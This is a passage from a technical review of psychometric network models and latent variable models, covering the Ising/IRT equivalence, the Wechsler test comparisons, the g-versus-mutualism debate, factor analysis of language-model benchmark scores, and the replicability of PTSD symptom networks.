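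The choice of diagonal also changes the traits. With 0.5, 1 and 0.5 on the diagonal, two traits describe the same network, one with discriminations of 1, 1 and 0 and the other with discriminations of 0, 1 and 1. (This solution is not in the chapter, but the formula for the links confirms it.) Each trait affects one pair of neighbours, so there is no longer a general trait or a contrast. The eight probabilities are the same as before. Marsman and colleagues use a larger network to show that the main eigenvector can change greatly with the diagonal, and they warn against interpreting discriminations that the data do not determine.

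### What kind of trait it is

Researchers who fit an item response model usually assume that the trait has a normal distribution in the population. In the proof, the traits are normal only among people who gave the same answers. In such a group, trait r has a mean of ½ Σᵢ aᵢᵣxᵢ, which is a weighted sum of the answers, and a variance of ½. The distribution in the whole population is a mixture of these normal distributions, one for every pattern of answers, and it need not look normal.

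When the links are weak, the mixture is close to a single bell curve. Strong links split it into two peaks, because most people then have nearly all the items or nearly none. If n items have equal links and thresholds of zero, f(t) has two peaks when the links exceed 1/n. Six items with links of 0.15 therefore produce one peak, and eight items with the same links produce two.

Marsman and colleagues simulated answers from a 20-item network with equal links, using 10,000 people in each data set, and fitted a Rasch model with a normally distributed trait. In the notation used here, the normal distribution passed a statistical check for link strengths up to about 0.054 and failed it from about 0.066. A mixture of two normal distributions fitted better when the links were strong. The usual item response model is therefore only an approximation to a network, and it fails for strongly connected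 networks, which matter most in the network theory of mental disorders.

Even so, two peaks in the trait's distribution would not be evidence for a network, because they could equally come from a common cause that some people have and others lack, such as an infection. The formula for f(t) contains the thresholds of all the items, so the distribution of the trait depends on how difficult the questions are. This favours the network reading, in which the trait is a by-product of how the items interact. If the trait were a common cause, such as pupils' ability, an examiner would not expect it to depend on the questions in the exam.

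### Test scores and other continuous measures

The Gaussian network model is the counterpart of the Ising model for continuous scores, and it assumes that the scores jointly follow a normal distribution. The link between two scores is their partial correlation with all the other scores held constant. In *Generalized Network Psychometrics* (2016), as elsewhere in this literature, two scores have no link if their partial correlation is zero.

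Waldorp and Marsman (2020) prove in *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* that a one-factor model implies a partial correlation network in which every pair of measures has a link. Miriam Forbes and colleagues had argued that partial correlations remove the variance that all the measures share. If so, data from a one-factor model should give an empty network, since the scores have nothing in common except the factor.

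The result follows from inverting the covariance matrix. Suppose that all loadings are positive. Let cᵢ be the ratio of shared to unique variance in test i, which is its squared loading divided by one minus its squared loading, and let s be the sum of these ratios over all the tests. Then

correlation = √(cᵢcⱼ / ((1 + cᵢ)(1 + cⱼ)))

partial correlation = √(cᵢcⱼ / ((1 + s − cᵢ)(1 + s − cⱼ)))

Holding the other tests constant removes only part of the factor's influence, so the partial correlation is never zero, but it shrinks as the number of tests grows. With loadings of 0.7, it falls from 0.33 for three tests to 0.06 for 16 and 0.01 for 100. Forbes and colleagues' worry is therefore mistaken for any real battery, although it would be correct for an infinitely long one.

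The 16 abilities in the mutualism example have the same correlations as a single-factor model with loadings of about 0.71, so they must also have the same network. Estimating that network from data would not reveal whether mutualism or a common factor produced the correlations.

### A common effect as a further explanation

The way people are selected into the data can also create associations. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, consider items that are independent in the population but together influence some effect. If researchers study only cases in which the effect occurred, the items can be correlated among those cases. Epidemiologists call this selection bias.

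In the simplest version, the probability that the effect occurs is

P(effect | x) = exp(½ω(Σᵢ xᵢ)²) / exp(½ωn²)

where n is the number of items. Multiplying this by the probability of n independent items gives the equal-link Ising model. Take two items that are unrelated and each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let ω be 0.5. The effect always occurs if the two agree and occurs 37% of the time if they differ. Among the cases with the effect, the items agree 73% of the time and correlate at 0.46, just like two items with a link of 0.5. For networks with unequal links, Kruis and Maris introduce one effect for each eigenvalue, as the latent variable model has one trait for each. (Their printed derivation of the traits gets the size of the discriminations wrong, but this does not affect the equivalence.)

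For example, managers might answer some items on a personality questionnaire differently from other people with the same trait score. From a common cause perspective, these items are biased and the questionnaire is flawed. But if certain traits help people become managers, the same items are informative, because they measure what companies select for.

The formula makes the effect as likely when every item is absent as when every item is present, although few clinics admit people who have no symptoms. Adding a constant to the sum in the formula removes this symmetry. The effect then becomes more likely with every additional symptom, and only the network's thresholds change. The essential condition is that each further symptom multiplies the chance of selection by more than the one before. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinic sees 1% of people with neither of two unrelated symptoms,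 2% of those with one and 10% of those with both. Among its patients, the odds of having one symptom are 2.5 times as high for those who have the other. If the figures are 1%, 10% and 20%, the odds are only a fifth as high, so having one symptom seems to make the other less likely.

Selection of this kind is a realistic concern in studies of patients, but it explains the positive manifold much less convincingly, because researchers have found the manifold in many different populations.

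### Where the equivalence ends

Any Ising network has an equivalent latent variable model, but that model may need nearly as many traits as there are items. Latent variables are useful because a few of them can summarise many items, so the interesting comparison is between a network and a model with only one or two traits. Networks with many missing links often have no equivalent model with so few traits.

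If ten symptoms form a ring, with each linked only to its two neighbours, describing them by traits takes at least eight traits, whatever values one chooses for the diagonal of the matrix of links. Deleting the last two rows and the first and last columns of that matrix leaves an eight-by-eight triangular matrix with a link in every diagonal position. This smaller matrix has rank eight, so the full matrix has rank at least eight. By the same argument, a chain of ten symptoms needs at least nine traits. The same minimums apply to factors when the scores are continuous.

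A ring network can look as if it had one strong factor. In a ring of four continuous scores, with partial correlations of 0.4 between neighbours and zero between opposite scores, the ordinary correlations are 0.59 between neighbours and 0.47 between opposites. The first principal component accounts for 66% of the variance, more than in most human test batteries. But a single factor cannot produce these correlations. With a single factor, the correlation of scores 1 and 2 times that of scores 3 and 4 would equal the correlation of scores 1 and 3 times that of scores 2 and 4, because both would equal the product of all four loadings. In the ring, the products are 0.35 and 0.22.

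Epskamp and colleagues illustrate the difference with two simulated data sets, each with 500 people and ten items. One came from a model with two correlated traits, each affecting five items. The other came from an Ising model with few links. They fitted a network to each data set with a method that can shrink all links a little or set weak links to exactly zero, and they chose the mix of the two that predicted most accurately. For the trait data, shrinkage alone worked best, and the network had two clusters and two dominant eigenvalues. For the network data, a setting that removes many links worked best, and no eigenvalue stood out. The clusters are expected, since *Exploratory graph analysis* notes that each latent variable should appear in a network as a group of strongly connected items.

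However, a network with missing links does not rule out latent variables. *The Gaussian Graphical Model in Cross-sectional and Time-series Data* (2016) points out that many methods for estimating networks always search for a solution with few links, so they may remove links that a factor model implies. For instance, if one factor underlies 16 tests with loadings of 0.7, every partial correlation is 0.06, but in a sample of 500 people each estimate has a standard error of about 0.045. A method that removes links that are not distinguishable from zero would delete many of them, and the network would look sparse even though one factor produced all the data.

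### Testing a sparse network against one factor

A better test looks at how the partial correlations relate to the ordinary ones. According to the two formulas above, a one-factor model with positive loadings never gives a partial correlation of zero, or a negative one. The partial correlation is also always weaker than the ordinary correlation if at least one other test depends on the factor, because s − cᵢ then exceeds cⱼ. *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations* (2016) is devoted to proving this last point. ("Zero-order" means that nothing is held constant.)

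Networks of influences can break all these rules. Suppose that two unrelated abilities each add half a point to a third for every point of their own, and that the independent parts of all three have the same variance. The two abilities have a correlation of zero, but their partial correlation is −0.20 when the third is held constant. Among people who are equally good at the third ability, those who are weaker in one of the other two tend to be stronger in the other. A single factor behind all three could not produce this pattern. A network drawn from these partial correlations would have a negative link between two abilities that do not affect each other, so its links can't simply be read as causal effects.

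van Bork and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Variable Models and Networks*, build a formal test on differences of this kind. They describe three predictions about correlations and partial correlations on which sparse networks and one-factor models diverge, and compare how likely each model makes the data in light of them. Comparing likelihoods is sensible because a partial correlation in a sample may exceed the ordinary one, or change sign, purely by chance.

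The test can show that one factor is a poor explanation of a set of scores compared with a sparse network, or the reverse. But each result leaves other explanations open:

- If the factor model does better, a dense network, such as the mutualism model with equal links, could still be responsible.
- If the sparse network does better, several factors might explain the data equally well. So might one factor together with a few pairs of tests that share something else, such as a similar format.

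The test is therefore most useful when a researcher's theory already specifies which links should be missing. It does little to rule out mutualism in general, because mutualism allows almost any pattern of links.

### Why equal fit does not settle the cause

Two models that fit equally well may not be equally believable. Van Bork and colleagues argue that a simple condition in one model often becomes a condition with no clear meaning in the equivalent model. In the network version of the three-item chain, for example, items 1 and 3 do not affect each other. In the first trait version, the effects of a general trait and a contrast cancel exactly, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the traits were real causes.

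The same reasoning can favour a common cause. With 16 items and one trait, 16 discriminations determine all 120 links, since each link is half the product of two discriminations. Someone who believes in the network has to explain why 120 separate influences follow such a simple rule. But if the links are all equal, both descriptions are simple and this argument favours neither.

Epskamp and colleagues also suggest that psychologists may do better to favor network models. They give the familiar reason that nobody has identified the common causes, and the proof does not strengthen that argument. They acknowledge that the equivalence holds in both directions, and that a network may fit well because an unobserved common cause produced its clusters.

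Marsman and colleagues distinguish between a statistical model, which describes the probabilities of the answers, and a conceptual model, which describes what causes them. Conceptual models that imply the same statistical model can imply different effects of changing an item, and the chain shows how much these effects can differ. The table gives the probability that item 1 is present when researchers observe item 2 and when they control it. For the common effect, researchers run the experiment on people who are already in the sample because of that effect.

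| | Network | Latent traits | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 2 observed to be present | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Item 2 observed to be absent | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Item 2 made present | 69% | 42% | 42% |
| Item 2 made absent | 23% | 42% | 42% |

In the network, fixing item 2 changes the influence item 1 receives through their link, as if item 1's threshold had moved. If latent traits explain the association, fixing item 2 leaves those traits unchanged, so item 1 keeps its overall probability of 42%. Item 1 also keeps that probability if the association is due to selection. The experiment could therefore show that item 2 affects item 1, but a null result would not distinguish traits from selection.

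Interventions may also help researchers choose between sets of traits. Romeijn and Williamson (2018), in *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling*, consider how interventions can help when data leave a latent variable model undetermined. In the chain, a treatment that acts on just one trait would change both item 1 and item 3 if the traits are a general trait and a contrast, but only one of those items if each trait belongs to a pair of neighbours.

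Even an experiment does not fully remove the equivalence. As Marsman and colleagues point out, an Ising model and an item response model can describe the answers people give after the treatment equally well. The experiment can reject a particular causal theory whose prediction was wrong, but a common cause theory can avoid even this if it allows the items to affect the trait. For example, if sleeping badly makes a person more depressed, and depression causes fatigue, then treating the insomnia should reduce the fatigue under this theory as well as under a network theory.

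## Ability tests taken once: people and language models

One round of ability tests can show which of several models best reproduces the correlations between the scores, but not what causes those correlations. Because mutualism with equal links implies the same correlations as one common factor, model fit can only count against a specific version of either theory, such as a particular set of factors or a network with particular links missing.

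### Networks and factors on the Wechsler tests

*Extending psychometric network analysis* (Kan, van der Maas and Levine, 2019) fits three models to the correlations among the 15 subtests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale in 1,800 Americans aged 16 to 89. In the first, four correlated factors (verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed) each account for their own subtests. The second adds a general factor, g, above these four to explain why they correlate. The third is a network of partial correlations between the subtests, without the links that a search procedure removed because they probably did not differ from zero.

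The χ² statistic measures how far a model's implied correlations are from the observed ones, and it falls whenever the model gains free parameters. The AIC and the BIC correct for this by adding a penalty for each parameter, which is 2 points in the AIC and, with 1,800 people, about 7.5 in the BIC. Lower totals are better. The RMSEA expresses misfit relative to the number of a model's restrictions. Researchers usually call values below 0.05 good and values below 0.08 acceptable.

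| Model | Free parameters | χ² | RMSEA | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four correlated factors | 36 | 897 | 0.07 | 969 | 1,167 |
| g above the four factors | 34 | 923 | 0.07 | 991 | 1,177 |
| Network with missing links | 64 | 130 | 0.02 | 258 | 610 |
| Network with all 105 links | 120 | 0 | 0.00 | 240 | 899 |

(The numbers of parameters follow from the published AIC values.) The search kept 49 of the 105 possible links. Compared with the g model, the network's 30 extra parameters add 225 points to the BIC's penalty but reduce χ² by 793. Kan and colleagues conclude that the evidence is clearly against g theory and favours mutualism. The network with all 105 links has a slightly better AIC than the sparse network, so the sparse network is probably a close approximation and not the exact truth.

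Most of the gap has little to do with g, however. The model with four correlated factors does not specify why the factors correlate, and its χ² is already 897. Adding g raises this by only 26. About 97% of the difference between the network and the g model therefore comes from the assumption that each subtest depends on exactly one of the four group factors. Someone who believes in g could drop that assumption, for example by letting arithmetic depend on both verbal comprehension and working memory.

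The result does not favour mutualism over other theories without g either. Schmank and colleagues had fitted both kinds of model to the Hungarian version of the battery, and they think networks suit process overlap theory. A link between two subtests would then represent shared processes, and neither ability would need to help the other grow. Kan and colleagues also found a set of mutual influences that predicts exactly the same correlations among Spearman's six school and music measures as his single factor does.

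In *Investigating the Structure of Intelligence Using Latent Variable and Psychometric Network Modeling*, Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2021) repeated their Hungarian analysis on the American data, divided into three age groups of 400, 1,000 and 400 people. The factor models fitted acceptably in every age group (RMSEA 0.07), and the networks fitted almost perfectly. In the oldest group, arithmetic clustered with the verbal tests instead of the working memory tests, which a factor model with fixed groups of tests cannot represent.

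Schmank and colleagues drew a more modest conclusion than Kan and colleagues. They consider both kinds of model adequate and advise researchers to choose the one that matches their theory. This is sensible advice for researchers who already have a theory, but if they choose a model this way, they cannot then cite its good fit as evidence for the theory.

### A flexible model against a fixed one

Schmank and colleagues refused to compare the two kinds of model directly because their networks came from exploring the data, while the factor models were set beforehand. A draft of their Hungarian paper included the comparison, but they removed it before publication. The same objection applies to Kan and colleagues' main result. The AIC and BIC penalize the network for its 49 links, but not for the freedom to select them from 105 possible links after looking at the correlations.

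Kan and colleagues had anticipated this worry and tested it by simulation. They generated 1,000 samples of 1,800 people from the g model, searched each sample for a new network, and compared the models again. The network never had the lowest AIC or BIC. The g model had the lowest BIC in 99.8% of the samples and the lowest AIC in 87%, and the four-factor model was lowest in the rest. So if the g model were exactly right, the freedom to choose links would not have produced the network's advantage.

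A slightly different g model could still be right. Kan and colleagues did not simulate a population in which g exists and some subtests depend on two group factors. They also generated samples directly from the observed American correlations, without any simplifying model. In those samples the extracted network always had the lowest BIC, although a sparse network had not generated the data. This confirms that the network describes the real correlations closely, but it also means that a network can have a lower BIC than the factor models without being the true model.

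A better check is to choose the links on some people and test them on others. Kan and colleagues did this with nine tests that 301 American schoolchildren had taken in the 1930s. They split the children at random, extracted a network from one half and fitted it to the other. In the first half, the BICs were nearly equal, at 3,912 for the g model and 3,913 for the network. In the second half, which had not been used to choose the links, the network fitted better, with a BIC of 3,817 against 3,835 for the g model and an RMSEA of 0.08 against 0.12.

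They also extracted a network from the scores of 1,876 adults aged 35 to 54 on seven short telephone tests. A network with the same links fit older people's scores well. Among those aged 65 and over, its RMSEA was 0.04, compared with 0.13 for a model with two correlated factors.

These checks make it unlikely that the networks fit chance patterns in the data, but neither provides evidence for or against g. The schoolchildren's tests form three group factors. Three loadings on g can reproduce the three correlations between them, so the g model fits exactly as well as a model with three correlated factors and no g. The telephone tests form only two factors, which is too few to determine the loadings on g, and Kan and colleagues left g out. A link in a network also need not be an influence between abilities. The strongest link in the telephone network, with a partial correlation of about 0.73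 in every age group, is between immediate and delayed recall of words, and people who take in few words at the start have few to recall later.

The most convincing reply to the flexibility objection came a year later. In *How to Compare Psychometric Factor and Network Models*, Kan, de Jonge and colleagues (2020) extracted a network from the 1,800 Americans, this time with 53 links, and fitted it to the 1,112 Hungarians. They set the 52 missing links to zero and re-estimated the strengths of the others. The network fitted well and had a lower AIC and BIC than the g model. It also did better than a bifactor model, in which every subtest depends directly on g as well as on a group factor. Because the Hungarian scores were not used to choose the links, the analysis tested a prediction about which links would be missing.

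Their article replied to the psychologist Dennis McFarland, who had reported that factor models fit the ordinary correlations better than networks do. They found that his software had treated the network's partial correlations as ordinary correlations, which made the network's fit values meaningless.

The comparison is still uneven because the factor models came from the test manual and from theory, and nobody had first improved them on the American data. Kan and colleagues acknowledge that factor models they did not consider might have done better. A fairer comparison would let a search add paths to the factor model in the American sample as well, then test both models on the Hungarian data. The two countries also used versions of the same battery. If two subtests correlate because they have a similar format, that correlation would reappear in Hungary whatever explains the positive manifold.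 Testing the models on other batteries would help, but *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* notes that few studies have applied network methods to current batteries.

### Does g become stronger with age?

Researchers can also use one-time data to compare people of different ages. If g arises because abilities help one another grow, it should be weak in small children and stronger later. Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, tested this with 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. For each age group he estimated omega hierarchical, the share of the variance in total scores that the general factor accounts for. This share rose only weakly between ages 2.5 and about 10.

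Even this small rise may have come from the tests, because Gignac's age groups had taken different numbers of subtests. Omega hierarchical increases with the number of subtests, since the parts specific to each subtest average out in the total. If every subtest has a loading of 0.7 on g and there are no group factors, omega is 0.79 with four subtests and 0.88 with eight, although g is equally strong in both cases. The average loadings on g suggested that the different numbers of subtests explained much, perhaps all, of the rise. Gignac concluded that the data failed to confirm mutualism, but stressed the study's limitations.

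The result is some evidence against mutualism, but it is less decisive than it looks, because g also grew stronger in van der Maas and colleagues' 2006 simulations when the abilities had correlated limits and no links. If g does not strengthen with age, that is a problem for their growth equation, whether the correlations come from links or from limits. The result favors only theories of g that do not use that equation. The equation also does not specify when growth happens, so supporters of mutualism could argue that g strengthens before age 2.5, but this would make the prediction much harder to test.

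The trend is also difficult to measure. Savi and colleagues warn that poor measurement scales, and tests that are too easy or too hard for some test-takers, can distort such developmental trends.

Gignac tested mutualism in a different way in 2016. He expected it to leave positive correlations between tests after g was removed, and he did not find them in several data sets. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that this expectation is wrong, as the equal-link model shows. Such correlations would not have been strong evidence for mutualism anyway, because g theorists can also explain them. Kan and colleagues recount that Cyril Burt had found by 1909 that one factor left positive correlations unexplained, and that psychologists responded by adding group factors.

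### Language models as test-takers

Researchers have recently applied the same analysis to large language models. Each model is a test-taker, and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks with known answers) is a subtest. The largest such study, Ilić and Gignac (2024), covered 591 models and 12 benchmarks. According to David Krakauer's summary in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor achievement instead of intelligence, because the scores seemed to reflect acquired knowledge and gave little evidence of fluid reasoning.

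Krakauer's own data cover 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores are missing. Eight of the benchmarks share enough models to be compared, and all 28 correlations between them are positive, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96. However, Krakauer accepted correlations based on as few as five models.

His main analysis uses the 19 models that have scores on all of the following benchmarks:

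- MMLU, a test of general knowledge
- GSM8K, arithmetic word problems at primary school level
- MATH, problems from mathematics competitions
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- GPQA Diamond, science questions at doctoral level

The first component accounts for 90% of the variance, far more than in human test batteries. The correlations are this high because nearly every later model in the set is better than nearly every earlier one at everything. A psychologist who gave the same battery to five-year-olds and adults and pooled their scores would also find very high correlations. The 90% figure therefore does not mean that language models are more general than people.

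Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model lay above or below it. Release date accounted for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. After he removed this trend, all ten correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. There is thus a general factor among these models beyond the field's steady improvement, though the 19 models come from a handful of companies and are not an independent sample.

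The "rise and fall" in the title refers to the share of variance that the first component accounts for in each period. On four of the benchmarks, that share is 79% in the earliest period (three models), 92% between March 2023 and March 2024 (eight models), 80% in the following half-year (seven models) and 64% from September 2024 (four models). On all five benchmarks, Krakauer has enough data only for the two middle periods, with seven models in each, and the share falls from 92% to 77%. He attributes the fall to companies specializing their models instead of all building larger versions of the same design.

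Seven models per period are too few to establish this. The two percentages correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. If these were single correlations from seven models each, the difference would be smaller than its standard error. Krakauer shows that each period has a significant first component, but he does not test the difference between the periods directly. A cumulative analysis showed a significant break in early 2024, though he points out that its successive values share almost all their models.

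Even if the correlations did fall, the cause could be higher scores rather than specialization. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the maximum on a benchmark, they differ less from one another, so chance variation in scoring makes up more of the remaining differences and correlations weaken.

The 64% figure is weaker still. Krakauer compared his results with shuffled scores, in which any correlation is due to chance. With eight models and four benchmarks, the first component of the shuffled scores explained more than 61% of the variance in 5% of cases. With only four models, chance produces even higher values, so 64% could easily be an accident. He found no significant second component in any of the seven analyses where he could run this check, and he calls the idea of a new dimension of ability suggestive. Companies often stop reporting scores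 on older benchmarks, so only four of the 22 models in the four-benchmark set date from September 2024 or later, and the analysis provides little evidence about current systems.

### Negative correlations that the method creates

Krakauer also removed the first component from the five benchmarks and correlated what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs between skills, which the general factor had hidden.

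The average would have been close to this whatever the models were like. All five benchmarks have nearly the same weight in the first component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average from its five standardized scores. What remains must add up to zero for every model, and a sum that is always zero has no variance. If v is the variance of one remainder and c is the average covariance between two of them, then

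5v + 20c = 0

because five remainders form 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs. Hence c = −v/4, and if the variances are equal, the average correlation is −0.25. For k benchmarks it is −1/(k − 1), so four benchmarks would give −0.33. Scores that depend equally on a single common cause, with no trade-offs of any kind, would produce the same negative values.

Departures from −0.25 could still be informative. The remaining correlation is 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, and −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. But these values describe only the last 10% of the variance among 19 models. Krakauer's correlations with only the time trend removed are safer, since nothing forces them to be negative. They suggest the same two pairs, with 0.90 for GSM8K and HumanEval and 0.86 for MATH and GPQA Diamond, against 0.47 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Harder reasoning tasks may really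 form one group and simpler procedural tasks another. These figures show no sign that one skill grows at the other's expense.

### Why benchmark scores correlate

Scale is the most obvious candidate for a common cause. If larger models trained with more computing power are better at every task, differences in size will make all the scores correlate. Removing the time trend does not rule this out, because companies often release small and large models together, as with the three sizes of Claude 3 in Krakauer's data. He has parameter counts for only 13 of the 39 models, too few to check how much of the factor is due to size.

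Release date stands in for the computing power, data and training methods available at the time, so removing the trend also removes some of the effect of these causes. But subtracting a straight line removes too little if progress is uneven. Krakauer found that the best MMLU and GPQA Diamond scores over time follow an S-shaped curve more closely than a line, and any bend that the benchmarks share stays in the scores as extra correlation. The 77% could therefore be too low or too high as an estimate of what the models have in common apart from their date.

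Krakauer also mentions that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Text used to train every model can help all of them, but it cannot explain why some score higher than others, and correlations depend only on those differences. Training data can produce a general factor if some models learn from more or better text than others and that text helps on several benchmarks at once. Deliberate preparation could have the same effect, because companies know the benchmarks in advance and a company that works hard to raise its scores will probably raise them on many benchmarks.

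Transfer between skills would be closer to mutualism. Learning to program might improve a model's mathematics, and mathematics might improve its answers to science questions. In the equal-link model with five abilities and independent limits, links of 0.17 would give the average correlation of 0.71 that remained after Krakauer removed the time trend. A common cause or overlapping processes could produce this correlation just as well. Some overlap is certain, because every benchmark requires a model to understand written instructions.

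The scores of finished models cannot separate these explanations, because companies usually change the size, data and training method together. To find out whether programming helps with science questions, a researcher would have to train two models that differ only in the amount of code in their training data, and compare their science scores. Varying only the size would test the effect of scale.

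## Symptom networks estimated from one-time surveys

Researchers usually estimate symptom networks from questionnaires that each person fills in once. The resulting diagrams show symptoms as circles and the statistical associations between them as lines, although they look like maps of causes.

### From a questionnaire to a network

Take a survey of 16 symptoms. To estimate a network, one predicts each symptom from the 15 others. In the regression for insomnia, the coefficient of fatigue is the average difference in insomnia between people who differ by one point in fatigue but have equal scores on the other 14 symptoms. The regression for fatigue has a matching coefficient for insomnia. With b₁₂ and b₂₁ for the two coefficients, the link is

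partial correlation = ±√(b₁₂ × b₂₁)

with the sign that the coefficients share. Coefficients of 0.30 and 0.20, for example, give a link of 0.24. Williams and Rast (2019), in *Back to the basics*, describe an equivalent route through the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Standardizing its entries and reversing their signs gives all the partial correlations at once. For yes-or-no symptoms, researchers use logistic regressions instead, and the result is an Ising model.

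Sixteen symptoms have 120 possible links, and because of sampling error, hardly any estimate is exactly zero. Fried, Eidhof and colleagues (2018) report in *Replicability and Generalizability of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder (PTSD) Networks* that most earlier network studies of post-traumatic stress had only about 200 participants. In a sample of that size, a partial correlation has a standard error of about 0.07. Even if no links existed, roughly 38 of the 120 estimates would be above 0.07 or below −0.07.

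Researchers therefore add a penalty for links. The graphical lasso, the usual method for continuous scores, looks for the network that maximizes

fit to the data − λ × (total size of the links)

In the simplest case of penalized regression, where the predictors are uncorrelated, the penalty moves every coefficient towards zero by λ and stops at zero. With λ = 0.05, an estimate of 0.30 becomes 0.25 and an estimate of 0.04 becomes zero. Researchers commonly choose λ by cross-validation, in which they fit the network to part of the data with several values of λ and keep the one that best predicts the rest.

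The penalty removes many false links, but it also weakens the real ones and deletes some of them. A missing line in the diagram therefore means only that the link did not improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

### How much evidence there is for a link

An estimated network may show no line between two symptoms because the data are evidence against a link or because they are inconclusive. *Testing Conditional Independence in Psychometric Networks* uses Bayesian methods to distinguish these cases. *Bayesian Analysis of Cross-Sectional Networks* is a tutorial on calculating the evidence for or against each link and the uncertainty about the network as a whole.

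A simplified version of the calculation shows how many people this takes. Let r be the estimated link and s its standard error, about 1/√n for n people. Suppose that links, where they exist, are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The data then favour the absence of a link over its presence by a factor of

√(1 + 0.2²/s²) × exp(−½ × (r/s)² × 0.2²/(0.2² + s²))

When this number is below 1, its inverse is the factor in favour of a link.

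| Estimated link | 400 people | 2,500 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 to 1 against a link | 10 to 1 against |
| 0.05 | 2.6 to 1 against | 2.2 to 1 for |
| 0.10 | 1.6 to 1 for | over 20,000 to 1 for |
| 0.15 | 17 to 1 for | overwhelming |

A factor of 10 is a common threshold for strong evidence. With 400 people, even an estimate of exactly zero falls short of it, and an estimate of 0.10, which is barely significant in an ordinary test, provides almost no evidence either way. The exact factors depend on the assumed spread of 0.2, but small links need large samples under any reasonable spread.

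### What else can produce a link

Even a link with overwhelming support is only an association that remains after controlling for the other symptoms. One symptom may cause the other, or each may cause the other, but a link can also arise in several other ways.

The most obvious alternative explanation for a link between two symptoms is an unmeasured cause. For example, chronic pain can disturb both sleep and concentration. If a survey has no question about pain, adjusting for the other answers removes the resulting association only to the extent that those answers reflect pain.

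Imprecise measurement has a similar effect. Suppose that worry causes insomnia and insomnia causes fatigue, that each pair correlates at 0.6, and that worry has no other connection with fatigue. Worry and fatigue then correlate at 0.36, and controlling for insomnia should reduce this to zero. But if only 70% of the variance in the insomnia question reflects actual insomnia, a link of 0.14 between worry and fatigue remains. This is a serious problem because symptom surveys often have only one question for each symptom.

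Two questions can also overlap in meaning. *Longitudinal network structure of depression symptoms and self-efficacy in low-income mothers* notes that its depression questionnaire has separate items for sadness, lack of happiness, depressed mood and feeling blue. In Fried and colleagues' data on post-traumatic stress, the strongest average links connect intrusive memories with flashbacks (0.32), avoiding thoughts with avoiding situations (0.32), nightmares with sleep problems (0.31) and detachment with emotional numbing (0.26). Some of these links may well be causal, since nightmares, for example, wake people up. But a person with frequent nightmares could also reasonably count them as a sleep problem when answering the questionnaire.

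Selecting people by their total score also creates links, usually negative ones. If nine unrelated symptoms are each present in half the population, and a study admits only people with at least five, any two symptoms correlate at −0.08 among those admitted. This happens because someone who lacks one symptom must have more of the others to qualify. With the other seven held constant, the link is −0.19. In a real sample of patients, this effect would weaken or hide positive links.

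### The dispute over replication

If networks describe how symptoms are related, different samples from similar populations should produce similar networks. In 2017, Forbes, Wright and colleagues, in *Evidence that psychopathology symptom networks have limited replicability*, tested this with symptoms of depression and generalized anxiety in two very similar epidemiological samples. They also split each sample at random into halves, ten times, and compared the halves. They estimated four kinds of network:

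- association networks, which use ordinary correlations
- concentration networks, which use penalized partial associations
- relative importance networks, which weight a link by how much one symptom helps to predict another
- directed acyclic graphs, which have arrows but no loops

The association networks were stable. The other three kinds replicated poorly, both between samples and between methods. Only 13–21% of links appeared consistently across these six networks (three per sample), and 44% of the symptoms ranked as the most influential on at least one measure in at least one network. Forbes and colleagues thought measurement error in single symptoms was a likely reason for the poor replication.

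Borsboom and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *False alarm?* (2017) and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that all four kinds of network replicated very well, across the two samples and across the halves. They attributed the difference partly to mistakes in how Forbes and colleagues had estimated the relative importance networks, and partly to the measures of agreement. They argued that it was wrong to expect different kinds of network to have the same links. This objection is convincing for the 13–21% and 44% figures, because both count disagreement between methods as well as between samples, and a method that allows no loops has to produce a different diagram from one that ignores direction.

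Borsboom and colleagues also objected that the interviews skipped questions. In such surveys, people who deny the main symptoms of a disorder are not asked about the others, which researchers may record as absent. Suppose 20% of people are asked about two further symptoms, and in this group the two are unrelated and each present in half. If everyone else is recorded as having neither, the two symptoms correlate at 0.44 in the full sample. Such a correlation may replicate in another survey that uses the same interview, so the objection weakens the data as evidence for both sides.

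In *Further evidence that psychopathology networks have limited replicability and utility*, Forbes and Wright stood by their conclusion and cited a second commentary, by Steinley and colleagues, as conclusive evidence. Steinley and colleagues had compared networks with resampled data that kept each person's number of symptoms and each symptom's frequency fixed. This comparison is less conclusive than Forbes and Wright suggested, because in an Ising network with equal links, all tables of answers with the same row and column totals are equally likely. The resampled data would therefore look just like the real data however strong the links were.

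### Four samples of trauma patients

Fried and colleagues then took the question to patients. Their four samples differed in nationality, type of trauma and severity:

| Sample | People | With (probable) PTSD | Sum of link sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at a Dutch centre for complex trauma | 526 | 68% | 7.05 |
| Patients at a Dutch anxiety clinic | 365 | 100% | 6.59 |
| Danish soldiers in treatment | 926 | 59% | 7.37 |
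| Refugees in treatment in Denmark | 965 | 100% | 6.02 |

They estimated the four networks jointly. Their method penalizes both links and differences between the networks, and cross-validation sets the strength of the second penalty. If the samples have little in common, this penalty falls to about zero and the networks are in effect estimated separately.

The sizes of the 120 links correlated between 0.62 and 0.74 across the six pairs of samples. Every pair of networks differed on an overall test, but only two to eight individual links per pair differed significantly. Fried and colleagues concluded that the networks were considerably similar.

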